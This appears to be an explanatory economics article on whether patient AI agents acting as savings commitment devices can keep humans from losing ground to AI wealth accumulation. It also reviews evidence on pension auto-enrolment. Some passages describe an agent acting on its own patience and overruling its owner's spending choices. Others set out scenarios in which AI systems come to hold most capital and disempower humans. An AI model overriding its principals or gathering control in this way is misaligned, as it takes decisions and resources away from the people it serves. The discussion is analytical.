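# AI agents as commitment devices: can patient agents make their human principals more patient, and who keeps the gains?

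## What does it mean for an agent to make someone more patient?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person, such as booking travel or paying for goods, with some freedom over how it does them. A commitment device is an arrangement someone makes now that penalizes or prevents departing from a plan later. One example is a savings account with a penalty for early withdrawal. An AI agent that manages money could serve the same purpose by continuing to save when its owner would rather spend. A longer-run worry is that AI agents willing to wait for their returns will accumulate wealth faster than people do. If the agents save on their owners' behalf, the owners may grow richer too.

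In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can be a person or a group. AI adds a third party, the provider, which is the company that builds or runs the agent. The provider's interests can differ from the principal's and from whatever goals the agent pursues.

### What personal agents do with money in late 2026

Two widely used personal agents, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, can already shop for their users. OpenAI gave Dots a payment system in November 2026. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Meta also requires a separate approval for each purchase Muse makes, even when the shopper has connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK*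 (2026). OpenAI expects to eventually let users approve purchases in advance within spending limits, categories or time periods.

An agent can save someone money without making them more patient. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples that include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. Such help lets the user pay less for the same things, but it doesn't change the choice between spending now and spending later, which is what patience concerns.

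Agents that handle savings and investments mostly have narrower authority. *Claude Adds Bank Account Connections for Personal Finance* (Levytam, 2026) describes a trial feature of Anthropic's Claude that analyses spending and upcoming bills but is not allowed to move or invest money. Similarly, Muse can read balances and investment holdings through the financial technology company Plaid and offer guidance on them. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four large American firms (JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab) announced within one week in October that outside agents could not move customers' money. JPMorgan is building its own cash-management tool. Some customers give their passwords to an agent, which breaks the banks' terms of service, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

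Brokers have gone further. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the German firm Scalable Capital lets customers set up savings plans and place trades through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The customer must approve trades, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. An agent's mandate sets out what it may do, for what purpose, for how long and subject to what checks. The widest mandate belongs to the trading agents that Robinhood, an American brokerage, began offering to its roughly 29 million customers in September. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) explains that each agent gets a dedicated account, and that the customer can cap the size of its trades and choose whether to confirm them first. A customer can tell the agent to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold.

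An agent with standing authority over someone's investments already exists, but its purpose is trading. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told customers that the company wants to be "the best place in the world for active traders". Someone who plans to leave money alone for thirty years may want something different from their provider.

An agent can make its principal richer without making the principal more patient. Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn no interest, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), largely because they rarely shop for better rates. An agent that moved the money to a better account would raise the return on money its owners had already left unspent. Determining whether an agent has changed someone's patience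 requires a measure of patience.

### Discounting, with and without present bias

A person's discount rate measures how much less they value a benefit for each year it is delayed, and patience means having a low discount rate. The discount factor, written δ, is often easier to work with. It is the share of its value that a benefit keeps after one period of waiting. Someone with a monthly factor of 0.99 values a dollar due next month at 99 cents and a dollar due in a year at about 89 cents, so they would need roughly $113 in a year to give up $100 today.

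In the standard model, exponential discounting, a person chooses the plan with the highest value of

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

where u₀ is the benefit enjoyed now, u₁ the benefit next period, and so on. Each extra period of delay costs the same fraction of value, wherever it falls. When this person compares two dates, only the gap between them matters, so a plan that looks best in January still looks best in June unless something new has happened. Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, a set of lectures at MIT, draws the consequence that exponential discounters have no use for commitment devices. Their later selves will do what they want anyway.

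The quasi-hyperbolic model changes one thing. It multiplies every future period by an additional factor β, which lies below 1 for anyone with present bias:

u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

Present bias is extra weight on the immediate moment. The factor β reduces the value of everything after the present by the same proportion, so the person discounts between any two future dates by δ alone.

Suppose β is 0.7 and the monthly δ is 0.99, and this person can have $100 at one date or $110 a month later. If the earlier date is today, the $110 is worth 0.7 × 0.99 × 110, or about $76, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are moved a year into the future, β applies to both and cancels out of the comparison, so the person prefers the $110.

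| When the person chooses | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, between today and next month | $100.00 | $76.23 | Take the $100 |
| Today, between months 12 and 13 | $62.05 | $67.57 | Wait for the $110 |
| In month 12, between months 12 and 13 | $100.00 | $76.23 | Take the $100 |

The second and third rows concern the same two payments. The person has learned nothing new and has the same β and δ, yet abandons the year-old plan on the day it falls due. An exponential discounter with the same δ would value the $110 at $108.90 on that day, against $100, and would always wait. The present-biased person needs more than $144 to give up $100 today and wait a month, but only a little over $101 if the month's wait starts next year.

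(The arithmetic treats money as if people spent it on the day it arrived. Someone with savings or a credit card can break that link, so experiments about work and effort often give a cleaner test than choices about cash.)

### Who sees the reversal coming

Much depends on whether the person in the table knows about the third row. Economists write β̂ for what someone believes their future β will be. Naive people believe it will be 1, so they expect to wait for the $110 and are surprised each time they don't. Sophisticated people know their true β and expect to give in. Most people are probably somewhere in between, aware of the problem but underestimating it. Even modest optimism can leave someone seeing nothing to guard against. The person in the table has a β of 0.7, but will predict that they will wait if their β̂ exceeds about 0.92.

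From today's perspective, waiting in month 12 is worth about $5.50 more than giving in ($67.57 against $62.05). A sophisticated person would pay up to that amount now to make sure they wait, while a naive person would pay nothing.

Schilbach collects evidence of both types. At three Boston-area health clubs, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that most customers chose a monthly fee of over $70 when they could have paid $10 a visit. They went 4.3 times a month on average, paying about $17 a visit, and those who cancelled had gone 2.31 months without using the gym. This looks like naivety, although a sophisticated person might also buy the membership so that free visits would tempt their future self to go. The long wait before cancelling is harder to explain that way.

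Supreet Kaur and colleagues found clearer signs of sophistication in a 13-month study of data-entry workers in India. The researchers offered a contract that paid the normal piece rate if the workers met a target they had chosen, and half that rate if they missed it. The contract could never pay more than the ordinary one, so an exponential discounter would have no reason to accept it, but workers chose a positive target 36% of the time. Being offered the contract raised output by 2.3%, about as much as an 18% increase in the piece rate would have. The workers who slackened most between paydays were also the most likely to accept it, as one would expect if they were using it to counter their own present bias.

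Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch ran an experiment that could distinguish the types. They gave 60 people a 21-day proofreading job, with evenly spaced deadlines for one group, no deadlines for another, and deadlines of their own choosing for the rest. Fully naive people would see no need to set deadlines, so they should do no better with the choice than with no deadlines. Fully sophisticated people should do best when they choose. The people who chose their own deadlines did better than those with none and worse than those given evenly spaced ones, which means they recognized the problem but underestimated it.

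### Commitment devices and the people who described them

Robert Strotz set out the theory in 1956 in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which showed that people who do not discount exponentially will generally want to abandon their own best plans. Those who foresee this can either precommit, which removes the later choice, or plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan they will actually follow. In the example above, a consistent planner gives up on the $110 and plans to take the $100, whereas precommitting would secure the extra $10.

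Thomas Schelling's 1978 essay *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management* lists everyday tactics people use to manage their own behavior, such as putting the alarm clock across the room or giving a trusted friend the authority to police their eating or smoking. The friend is an agent in the economist's sense, and an AI system with control of a bank account could take the friend's place.

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981) models the conflict as one within a person, between a planner who cares about the whole of life and a series of doers who each care only about their own moment and control what happens in it. The planner can change the doers' incentives or restrict their options by rule. Thaler and Shefrin compared this with the conflict between a firm's owners and its managers. In their model, someone who hires an AI agent to enforce a savings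 plan is using one agent to control another, and takes on any problems the new agent brings.

Schilbach notes that a commitment device helps only if a person has a self-control problem and at least partly knows it, and if the device works and the person believes that it does. Even then, people may not be willing to pay much for it. Katherine Milkman and colleagues let people listen to gripping audiobooks only at the gym. Of the participants, 61% would pay at least $1 for this arrangement, but only 10% would pay $20. The extra gym visits it produced dwindled over the nine-week study.

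The approval step in today's shopping agents protects users against an agent that buys the wrong thing, but it also gives the final decision to the doer at the checkout, when present bias is strongest. The advance limits that OpenAI expects to offer would come closer to a commitment device, provided that the user could not lift them immediately.

### Three ways for an agent to be patient

An agent can *enforce* patience that the principal already wants. The person in the table, looking a year ahead, prefers to wait for the $110. An agent that waits in month 12 follows that preference by applying the principal's own δ and ignoring β. A naive principal has the same preference but will never ask for help acting on it. Automatic enrolment in a pension, which makes saving the default (what happens if a person does nothing), can help such people without their asking.

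An agent can also supply patience that the principal lacks. Suppose someone has no present bias and a monthly δ of 0.9. They value $110 in a month at $99, today and at every later date, so they always take $100 now instead and never regret it by their own standards. They have no earlier plan to wait that an agent could enforce. An agent that waited for the $110 would leave them with more money but would overrule them each time, unless they had asked for an agent more patient than themselves or had come round to its view.

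Or the agent can *act on a patience of its own*, one that comes from its training or from goals the provider gave it. Suppose the agent acts as if its monthly discount factor were 0.999, and savings earn 0.5% a month. The agent will keep saving at any monthly return above about 0.1%. The principal from the table needs about 1%, even when planning calmly for next year, and so would rather spend. If savings earned 2%, the agent and the principal planning for next year would both choose to save, and nobody could tell from the account statements whose patience the agent was acting on. The difference would show when returns fell or the principal asked for the money.

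Delegation can therefore make people richer alongside their agents only if it leads them to save more and the arrangement lasts even when they want to cancel it. Even then, a growing balance benefits the principal only if the principal can eventually spend it or decide who gets it. The provider may take a share in fees, and the agent may keep control of the rest.

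## If patient agents accumulate faster, can delegation let humans keep pace?

Suppose humans own most of the world's wealth and a small group of patient holders owns the rest. The patient holders might be AI systems acting for themselves, companies run by such systems, or unusually thrifty people. Everyone earns the same return and nobody takes anything from anyone else. The humans' share still shrinks if they spend a larger fraction of their wealth each year than the patient holders do.

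### How a gap in spending becomes a gap in ownership

Leaving wages aside, wealth grows at the return it earns minus the share its owner spends. Someone who earns 5% a year on their wealth and spends 4% of it gets 1% richer each year.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Such a person spends a share of their wealth each year equal to their discount rate. To see why, let r be the return, ρ the discount rate and m the share spent. The person's best plan has spending grow at r − ρ a year, because a higher return rewards waiting and impatience favours spending sooner. Spending a constant share of wealth makes spending grow as fast as wealth does, at r − m, so m must equal ρ. *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors* (2009) gives the same result, and adds that with logarithmic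 utility the discount rate has no effect on which assets people choose. Impatient people who can buy the same assets as patient people therefore earn the same return on the wealth they keep.

Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth and spend 4% of their holdings a year, while the patient holders start with 10% and spend 1%. Both earn 5%. The ratio of human to patient wealth starts at 9 and shrinks by 3% a year, so the two groups hold equal wealth after ln(9)/0.03 years, or about 73.

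| Year | Human wealth | Patient holders' wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 25 | 116 | 27 | 81% |
| 50 | 148 | 74 | 67% |
| 73 | 187 | 185 | 50% |
| 100 | 245 | 546 | 31% |
| 200 | 665 | 29,810 | 2% |

The humans get richer throughout, and have doubled their wealth by the time they own half. But their relative position declines, which matters for anything people must outbid each other to get, such as land or political influence. The timing doesn't depend on the 5% return. If both sides earned 20%, the human share would still fall to half in year 73.

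### From Ramsey's families to machines that save

Frank Ramsey reached a similar conclusion in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which imagines families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. Families with a discount rate below the return on capital keep saving until they reach "bliss", Ramsey's word for the point where more income would not make them better off. The others run down their capital and then borrow until they can barely support themselves. Society ends up divided, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Economists now use "Ramsey's conjecture" for the claim that the most patient end up owning all the capital.

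The result depends on the families living forever. In the same paper, Ramsey considered people who start work with nothing, don't care about their heirs, and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people in that society hold more capital on average, but they don't pass it on, so the most patient never come to own all of it. People who are not the most patient may also keep some of the capital if people without any wealth keep entering the economy, as Bouché and Pakhnin prove in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*.

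Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that machine intelligence could bring the world closer to Ramsey's immortal families. If whoever controls resources today also controlled everything those resources produce, those whose values favor investment would gradually gain control of nearly everything. This hasn't happened, largely because people have been the most valuable resource, and a rich person in one generation can't own the people of the next. But someone who builds a machine can own both it and its output. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives would last for a very long time, possibly with machines holding a large share.

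In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain that while production needs workers, accumulating more capital lowers its return and raises wages. For example, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. This has limited the inequality that saving alone can cause. Full automation would remove this limit because robots would stay useful without more people to operate them. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this behavior. They suggest that AI agents may be much better than people at committing to a policy.

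In a June 2026 discussion with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, Patel added that selection will make firms and AI agents that grow more common than those that don't, whatever their designers intended. Most wealth will therefore tend to end up with entities that save heavily and keep saving however much they have. On this argument, that can happen without any AI turning on its makers. Patel pointed out that some people already behave this way, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn much of his Meta stock into income to spend but prefers to let it compound.

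### Putting the patient agent on the human's side

In the arithmetic above, the human share depends on how much leaves each account, regardless of who manages the money. If humans gave their wealth to agents that paid out only 1% a year, it would grow at 4%, as fast as the patient holders' wealth, and the human share would stay at 90%.

Humans could stabilize their share of wealth by delegating only part of what they own. Suppose they put half of their 90 units with patient agents and continue to spend 4% a year of the other half. The delegated 45 units grow as fast as the patient holders' 10, while the other 45 shrink relative to the total. The human share gradually falls to about 82% (45 out of 55) and stays there.

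*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) generalizes this reply. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources can use an analogous strategy to gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for arguments about AI safety, and agreed that researchers might try to make it true.

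This premise is demanding because the humans' AI has to be as good as its rivals at judging which resources will prove useful, and it has to follow an instruction as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". People also have to give it that instruction, and Christiano worried that some would instead hand their resources to an AI with other goals because doing so seemed sensible at the time.

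Christiano recognized that people may care less about the distant future than an AI does, but thought this would give the AI only a one-time advantage. The split account shows how that could work, since the human share falls by eight percentage points and then stops falling. (Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, replied that even a one-time loss could be very costly if people would, on reflection, have wanted to give the future more weight.)

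An agent that only enforced its owners' existing plans might not be patient enough to keep their share from shrinking. *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors* shows that over a long horizon a present-biased person with logarithmic utility spends like someone with a higher, constant discount rate. If the extra weight falls only on the immediate moment, that rate is ρ/β, where β is the present-bias factor from the previous section. Knowing about the bias doesn't reduce spending, because naive and sophisticated people spend the same amount when utility is logarithmic. Someone with a β of 0.7 who spends 4% of their wealth a year has an underlying discount rate (ρ) of 2.8%, so an agent that held them to their own plan would bring their spending down to 2.8%. The patient holders would still be spending only 1%, so the human share would still fall to half, in about year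 122 instead of year 73.

### Owners have to leave the gains alone

Suppose someone with $1 million would normally spend $40,000 of it in the first year, but a patient agent gives them only $10,000. Their wealth now grows at 4% instead of 1%, but it takes 46 years before they can spend as much as they would have without the agent. A person who signed up at 40 would be 86. If they withdraw more in the meantime, or borrow against the balance to spend more, they lose the faster growth.

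Someone who lives on a salary can leave their investments untouched for decades. Full automation would take away most of that income just when saving had become the main way to keep up. Trammell and Patel argue that a family that spent its fortune in such a world could hardly ever rebuild it, because its members could not earn a new one by working. They expect people to respond with stronger commitments, such as trusts that stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly.

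### Human accounts need the same returns

A difference in returns affects the human share as much as an equal difference in spending. If the patient holders earned 7% while humans earned 5%, and spending stayed at 1% and 4%, the human share would fall to half in 44 years. If human accounts matched the patient holders' spending but still earned two percentage points less, the fall to half would take 110 years.

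Rich investors already have some advantages. Trammell and Patel cite evidence collected by the economist Thomas Piketty that large American university endowments earned higher returns than small ones between 1980 and 2010, because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. AI may narrow the gap in skill, because anyone with a given budget for advice could buy the same advice. But it doesn't give small investors access to private companies, which include many AI start-ups and whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. An agent could help by pooling many small accounts, if companies and regulators allowed it.

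*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, uses the Industrial Revolution as a warning. European aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when it began, yet within two centuries they had become minor players. Their wealth was in land, while most of the growth came from factories, railways and new firms. Many of these firms started small and reinvested their own profits, so even an aristocrat who wanted a share of everything would have struggled to buy it. Some readers of the essay disputed the history, noting that the heirs of the nobility are still rich on average. But they could be rich and still have a much smaller share of total wealth, just as the humans in the table grow richer while their share falls.

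Another reader replied that the aristocrats lacked loyal experts, and would have known where to invest if the share of industrialists working entirely for them had matched their share of the capital. A capable agent would give a human owner that loyal expertise, but it would still face closed funding rounds. Trammell was fairly relaxed about access in the June discussion. He noted that, excluding the smallest companies, private firms make up well under 20% of the value of American companies, and guessed that buying a share of the whole economy would keep getting easier.

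Equal access also doesn't ensure that people take the same risks. Under simple assumptions, wealth grows fastest in the long run at the level of risk given by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose shares return five percentage points more than a safe asset on average, with a volatility of 20%. Putting a fraction f of a portfolio into shares then adds

0.05f − 0.02f²

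to its long-run growth rate. A cautious owner with 40% in shares gains about 1.7 points a year. The Kelly investor borrows to hold 125% and gains about 3.1 points. If both spent the same share of their wealth, a group of cautious owners who began with 90% would be down to half in about 150 years. An agent that respects a retired person's wish to avoid large losses will lose ground to one with no such person to answer to.

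### The gains have to belong to the owner

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that AIs will probably end up with almost all capital, because they will know more about new kinds of capital than human investors do. The reader who imagined loyal industrialists thought that solving the alignment problem would remove this disadvantage, since an owner's agent would have the same knowledge and use it for the owner.

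Fees could make humans fall behind even if their agents were otherwise loyal. If a provider charged 1% of assets a year, delegated human wealth would grow one percentage point a year more slowly than the wealth of patient holders who manage their own money. Humans who started with 90% of all wealth and delegated everything would still fall to half after about 220 years.

### If everyone delegates

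The argument so far has assumed that the return on capital stays fixed however much people save. The return would fall if millions of households became more patient at once and production still needed workers. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, treats the return as a price set by supply and demand. Firms pay less for each additional machine, and savers stop adding capital once the return, after wear and tear, has fallen to their discount rate. Ramsey found that capital stops growing at the same point in a society where everyone has the same discount rate.

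In a standard model, suppose capital receives 36% of output and loses 2.5% of its value a year, and technology doesn't improve. If everyone's discount rate fell from 4% to 1%, the capital stock would eventually grow to 2.6 times its original size, and wages would rise by about 42%. Owners would earn 1% on this larger stock instead of 4% on the smaller one, so their total income from capital would fall by about a third. Universal delegation would therefore make people in this economy better off largely through higher wages, which would also benefit those who had saved nothing.

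Under full automation, the return need not fall as capital accumulates. If every account earned 5% and paid out 1%, all of them would grow at 4% and the distribution of wealth would freeze. Humans as a group would keep their 90%, but an agent can't compound a balance of zero, and according to Trammell and Patel about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. They estimate that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95. (The coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has it all. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.)

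Albrecht doubts that the economy will reach that point. Capital can grow without limit while workers still earn something only if its return stays above what savers demand, however much capital accumulates. A shortage of land or energy could prevent that. Fast progress also makes equipment obsolete, so investors need a higher return to cover the loss. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could plausibly rise to 60% or 70% and then stop. But he assumes that savers demand a return of 3% to 5% a year. If patient agents did the saving and would accept 1%, capital would accumulate for longer before returns fell too low.

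Households might also start competing before full automation arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI will one day replace all human labor and the households that are richest on that day will control the most AI labor. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more AI labor. The total amount is fixed, so any household that gets more leaves less for the others.

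Each household therefore has a reason to save more than its neighbors. Since the households are identical, they all give up consumption to save more and end up with the same shares as before. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

| Forecast of when AI arrives | One-year interest rate without competition | One-year interest rate with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, AI forecaster | 3.05% | 9.85% |
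| Metaculus, forecasting platform | 3.07% | 16.34% |

Households in the competitive version start by saving around 80% of output. Without competition, their saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and expects real households to respond less strongly. The outcome also depends on the supply of AI labor being fixed. If saving could pay for more AI systems, some of the extra saving would add to the total instead of canceling out.

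Delegation could make such a race worse. Ordinary households would probably fall far short of Maresca's savings rates because they are inattentive, disagree about the future, or want to spend. An agent told to protect its owner's relative position would have none of these weaknesses and would know that other agents had received the same instruction. Each owner would be right to want such an agent, even though all of them might prefer that nobody had one.

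Spending limits that applied to everyone could stop a race like this. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, like the rule that makes American foundations spend 5% of their assets a year. A 4% minimum for the patient holders in the table would close the gap without humans having to save more. Trammell and Patel also consider a maximum rate, in effect a commitment device imposed by law, to stop people from permanently using up the assets they and their heirs will live on.

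### Whether anyone wants that much wealth

Imas doubted that many people would keep accumulating for its own sake. People's wants run out, and the rich have often accumulated to be admired, then bought things or built libraries. If people have all they want of what capital can produce, the return on capital will fall and the rich will have less reason to save. Ramsey's thrifty families similarly stop saving once they reach bliss.

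Trammell answered that a few exceptions would be enough. Someone who never feels they have enough will save more than someone who does, and in the long run will own most of the wealth. Such people exist now, and they existed in the past too, but those earlier ones died, and their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Others want wealth for what it can do. Political and religious groups may try to outspend each other indefinitely, and a utilitarian philanthropist might always see value in creating more happy lives. Imas had already accepted that Patel's story is "totally right" if someone does want accumulation for itself, and had no reply to the point about a few exceptions.

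Tiring of consumption can make people accumulate faster if they also value being wealthy. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) studies people who get satisfaction from both spending and owning wealth. If the appeal of owning more fades more slowly than the appeal of spending more, their spending eventually grows more slowly than their wealth. In one version, a hundredfold increase in wealth raises spending only tenfold, so someone who used to spend 4% of their wealth a year now spends 0.4%. That is a smaller share than the patient holders in the table spend, even though the person's discount rate hasn't changed.

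Satiation may also make delegation easier to sustain. An owner who has everything they want has little reason to withdraw money, and a patient agent could keep the account growing as fast as anyone else's. The owner would value the extra money for whom they could give it to and what they could influence with it, rather than for their own consumption, so they would need to keep control of the account long after they stopped needing the income.

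## How much do automatic saving and robo-advisers add?

Employers and investment firms have run simple versions of a patient agent for more than twenty years. Payroll systems move part of every wage into a pension, and apps make monthly deposits. Both save when the user might not, and neither needs any intelligence to do so. Researchers have followed users for long enough to see how much more they save and how much of that extra saving they later undo.

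### The first results from pension plans

Many Americans save for retirement in a 401(k), an employer's plan in which workers choose what share of each paycheck to save and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Traditionally, new employees had to sign up. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large company that had switched to automatic enrolment, so that new employees saved a default share of their pay unless they opted out. Among employees who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, participation rose from 37% to 86%, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024). Nearly two-thirds of those enrolled automatically had kept all the default settings, including the investments.

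A 2001 survey at another large employer helps explain why. 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Naive present-biased people would behave this way, but so would people who forgot.

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi asked workers to agree now to save more later, in a program they called Save More Tomorrow. People with present bias give a more patient answer when asked early. Workers who joined raised their contributions year after year. Benartzi, Thaler and Ehud Peleg later found that take-up rose from about 25% to about 85% when the increases became the default. Benartzi and Thaler estimated that automatic increases added $7.4 billion to American retirement savings in 2013, assuming that each person who accepted them saved an extra 3% of income.

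These results led Britain, New Zealand, Turkey and other countries to make automatic enrolment a national policy. In the United States, most new 401(k) plans must now have both automatic enrolment and automatic increases in contributions.

### What is left after people change jobs

Some of the economists who had documented the early gains later checked how much of the money stayed saved. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) uses records from nine American firms that introduced automatic features between 2005 and 2011. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment, two added automatic increases to existing automatic enrolment, and three introduced both at once. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

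Most earlier studies measured the saving of people who had stayed with their employer. Choi and colleagues included those who left, and built up each person's balance month by month:

bₜ = 1.05^(1/12) × bₜ₋₁ + cₜ(1 + mₜv)/12

Here b is the balance as a share of annual salary, c is the worker's contribution rate, m is the employer's match, and v is the share of the match that the worker keeps on leaving. Every account earns 5% a year, which removes the effect of good or bad years in the market. The researchers then subtracted withdrawals and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same final balance.

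A worker who contributes 3% of salary and gets a 50% match appears to be saving 4.5%. If they leave before they have a right to the match, their saving falls to 3%. If they also withdraw 42% of the balance, the average at these firms, it falls to about 1.7%.

By this measure, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income, automatic increases by 0.2%, and the two together by 0.8%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 0.3% for automatic increases, the figure that appears in NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024).) These are long-run averages that assume people behave the same way in every later job and that every employer has the same rules. For automatic enrolment alone, the estimate shrinks as the calculation takes in more of what people do:

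| What the calculation includes | Gain in saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, projected forward | 2.2% |
| Actual contributions over five years | 1.8% |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.5% |
| Withdrawals | 0.6% |

The gain falls to 1.8% because people hired under the old rules join late but then raise their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. A default can also keep some people at a lower rate than they would have chosen. This probably explains why, at the firm with the highest default, 5% of pay, automatic enrolment got more people to participate but had little effect on average contributions after a year.

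Withdrawals account for more than half of the total reduction. An employee who leaves can take the money out, usually paying income tax and, if they are under 59½, a 10% penalty. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the former employee a check, and almost none of that money stayed in retirement savings. Former employees with balances just above $1,000 withdrew about half of the money. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the people it brings in lose a larger share of their balances than other savers do.

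Automatic increases added little because most people turned them down. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Many of those who accepted would have raised their contributions anyway. The estimate of 0.2% is uncertain, since it comes from two firms and would be 0.7% without an adjustment for differences, such as pay, between the two groups of employees. Plans run by the investment company Vanguard have acceptance rates of 60% to 63%. Applying those rates raises the estimate to 0.9%, on the generous assumption that none of the additional people accepting would have saved more otherwise.

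For someone earning $50,000, 0.6% of income is $300 a year. Saved every year for forty years at 5%, that would grow to about $36,000, whereas the first-year estimate would have implied about $133,000. The $300 is also small compared with the spending gap between humans and the patient holders in the previous section. A household with $100,000 would have to spend $3,000 less a year to close that gap.

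In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, Munnell concludes from the reassessment that automatic features still help and do little harm. Whether they do harm depends partly on how people pay for the extra contributions.

### Where the extra money comes from

When Britain introduced automatic enrolment, it gave employers with 2 to 29 workers starting dates based on the last two digits of their payroll tax numbers. This made the timing effectively random across about 160,000 employers. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) compares workers whose employers started earlier with workers whose employers started later. Each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average person's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts.

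The new debt was about a fifth of the new pension saving. But employers had paid in about half of that saving, and the debt was roughly half of what employees had contributed themselves. People also became slightly more likely to have a mortgage, which is harder to interpret because they gained a home along with the loan.

There was little sign of financial distress, as loan defaults fell and credit scores rose a little. Borrowing a few pounds to stay enrolled could be sensible, because someone who opted out would have lost the employer's contribution. An earlier study of civilian US Army employees found no significant rise in most kinds of debt after four years, but its sample was too small to rule out an increase as large as Britain's.

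A pension balance can grow without its owner spending any less. In *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, Choukhmane and Palmer (2025) used bank records to measure spending directly as Britain raised the minimum pension contribution, from worker and employer combined, from 2% of salary to 5% in 2018 and 8% in 2019. For each £1 the increase took out of monthly pay, people cut their spending by 34p and covered the rest by running down their bank balances and borrowing more on credit cards.

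The average combines people with little money in the bank, who cut their spending the most, and those with plenty, who mostly moved savings from one account to another. Choukhmane and Palmer therefore argue that spending is the measure to use when judging whether a policy has corrected undersaving. An AI agent that managed only a pension could likewise report a rising balance while its owner's overdraft grew, so it would need access to all of the owner's accounts to measure whether it had increased their saving.

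### Saving over a working life

Automatic enrolment is too new for anyone to have followed people from enrolment at 25 to retirement. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) estimates what would happen, using data from more than 100 American plans and a panel of British workers. The gains after a year were as large as earlier studies had found. By the end of the third year they had shrunk to a modest average increase, although automatic enrolment still made savings much less unequal.

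People who were enrolled automatically also save less in their next job if they have to sign up for its plan. A 2019 draft by Choukhmane followed British workers who made this kind of move. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new plan than colleagues who had never been enrolled automatically, and their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay. If automatic enrolment had given them a habit of saving, they should have contributed more.

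The draft used a model of saving over a lifetime to project these patterns forward. In the model, workers who start late can make up for it by contributing more later, so automatic enrolment has almost no effect on most people's wealth at retirement. It does raise retirement wealth for the lowest earners, and 89% of the increase in their pensions adds to their total savings, compared with 62% for middle earners. These are projections, but the model, fitted to 34 American plans, also predicted fairly well how British workers would respond to Britain's reform.

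*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) found a more lasting effect among 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. The researchers randomly assigned employees to start with either 5% of their salary or nothing going into a savings account, and everyone could change the rate. After six months the researchers ended the matching payments some employees had received and asked everyone to decide whether to continue. Participation was 25% higher among those who had started at 5%, and their balances were still larger two years later.

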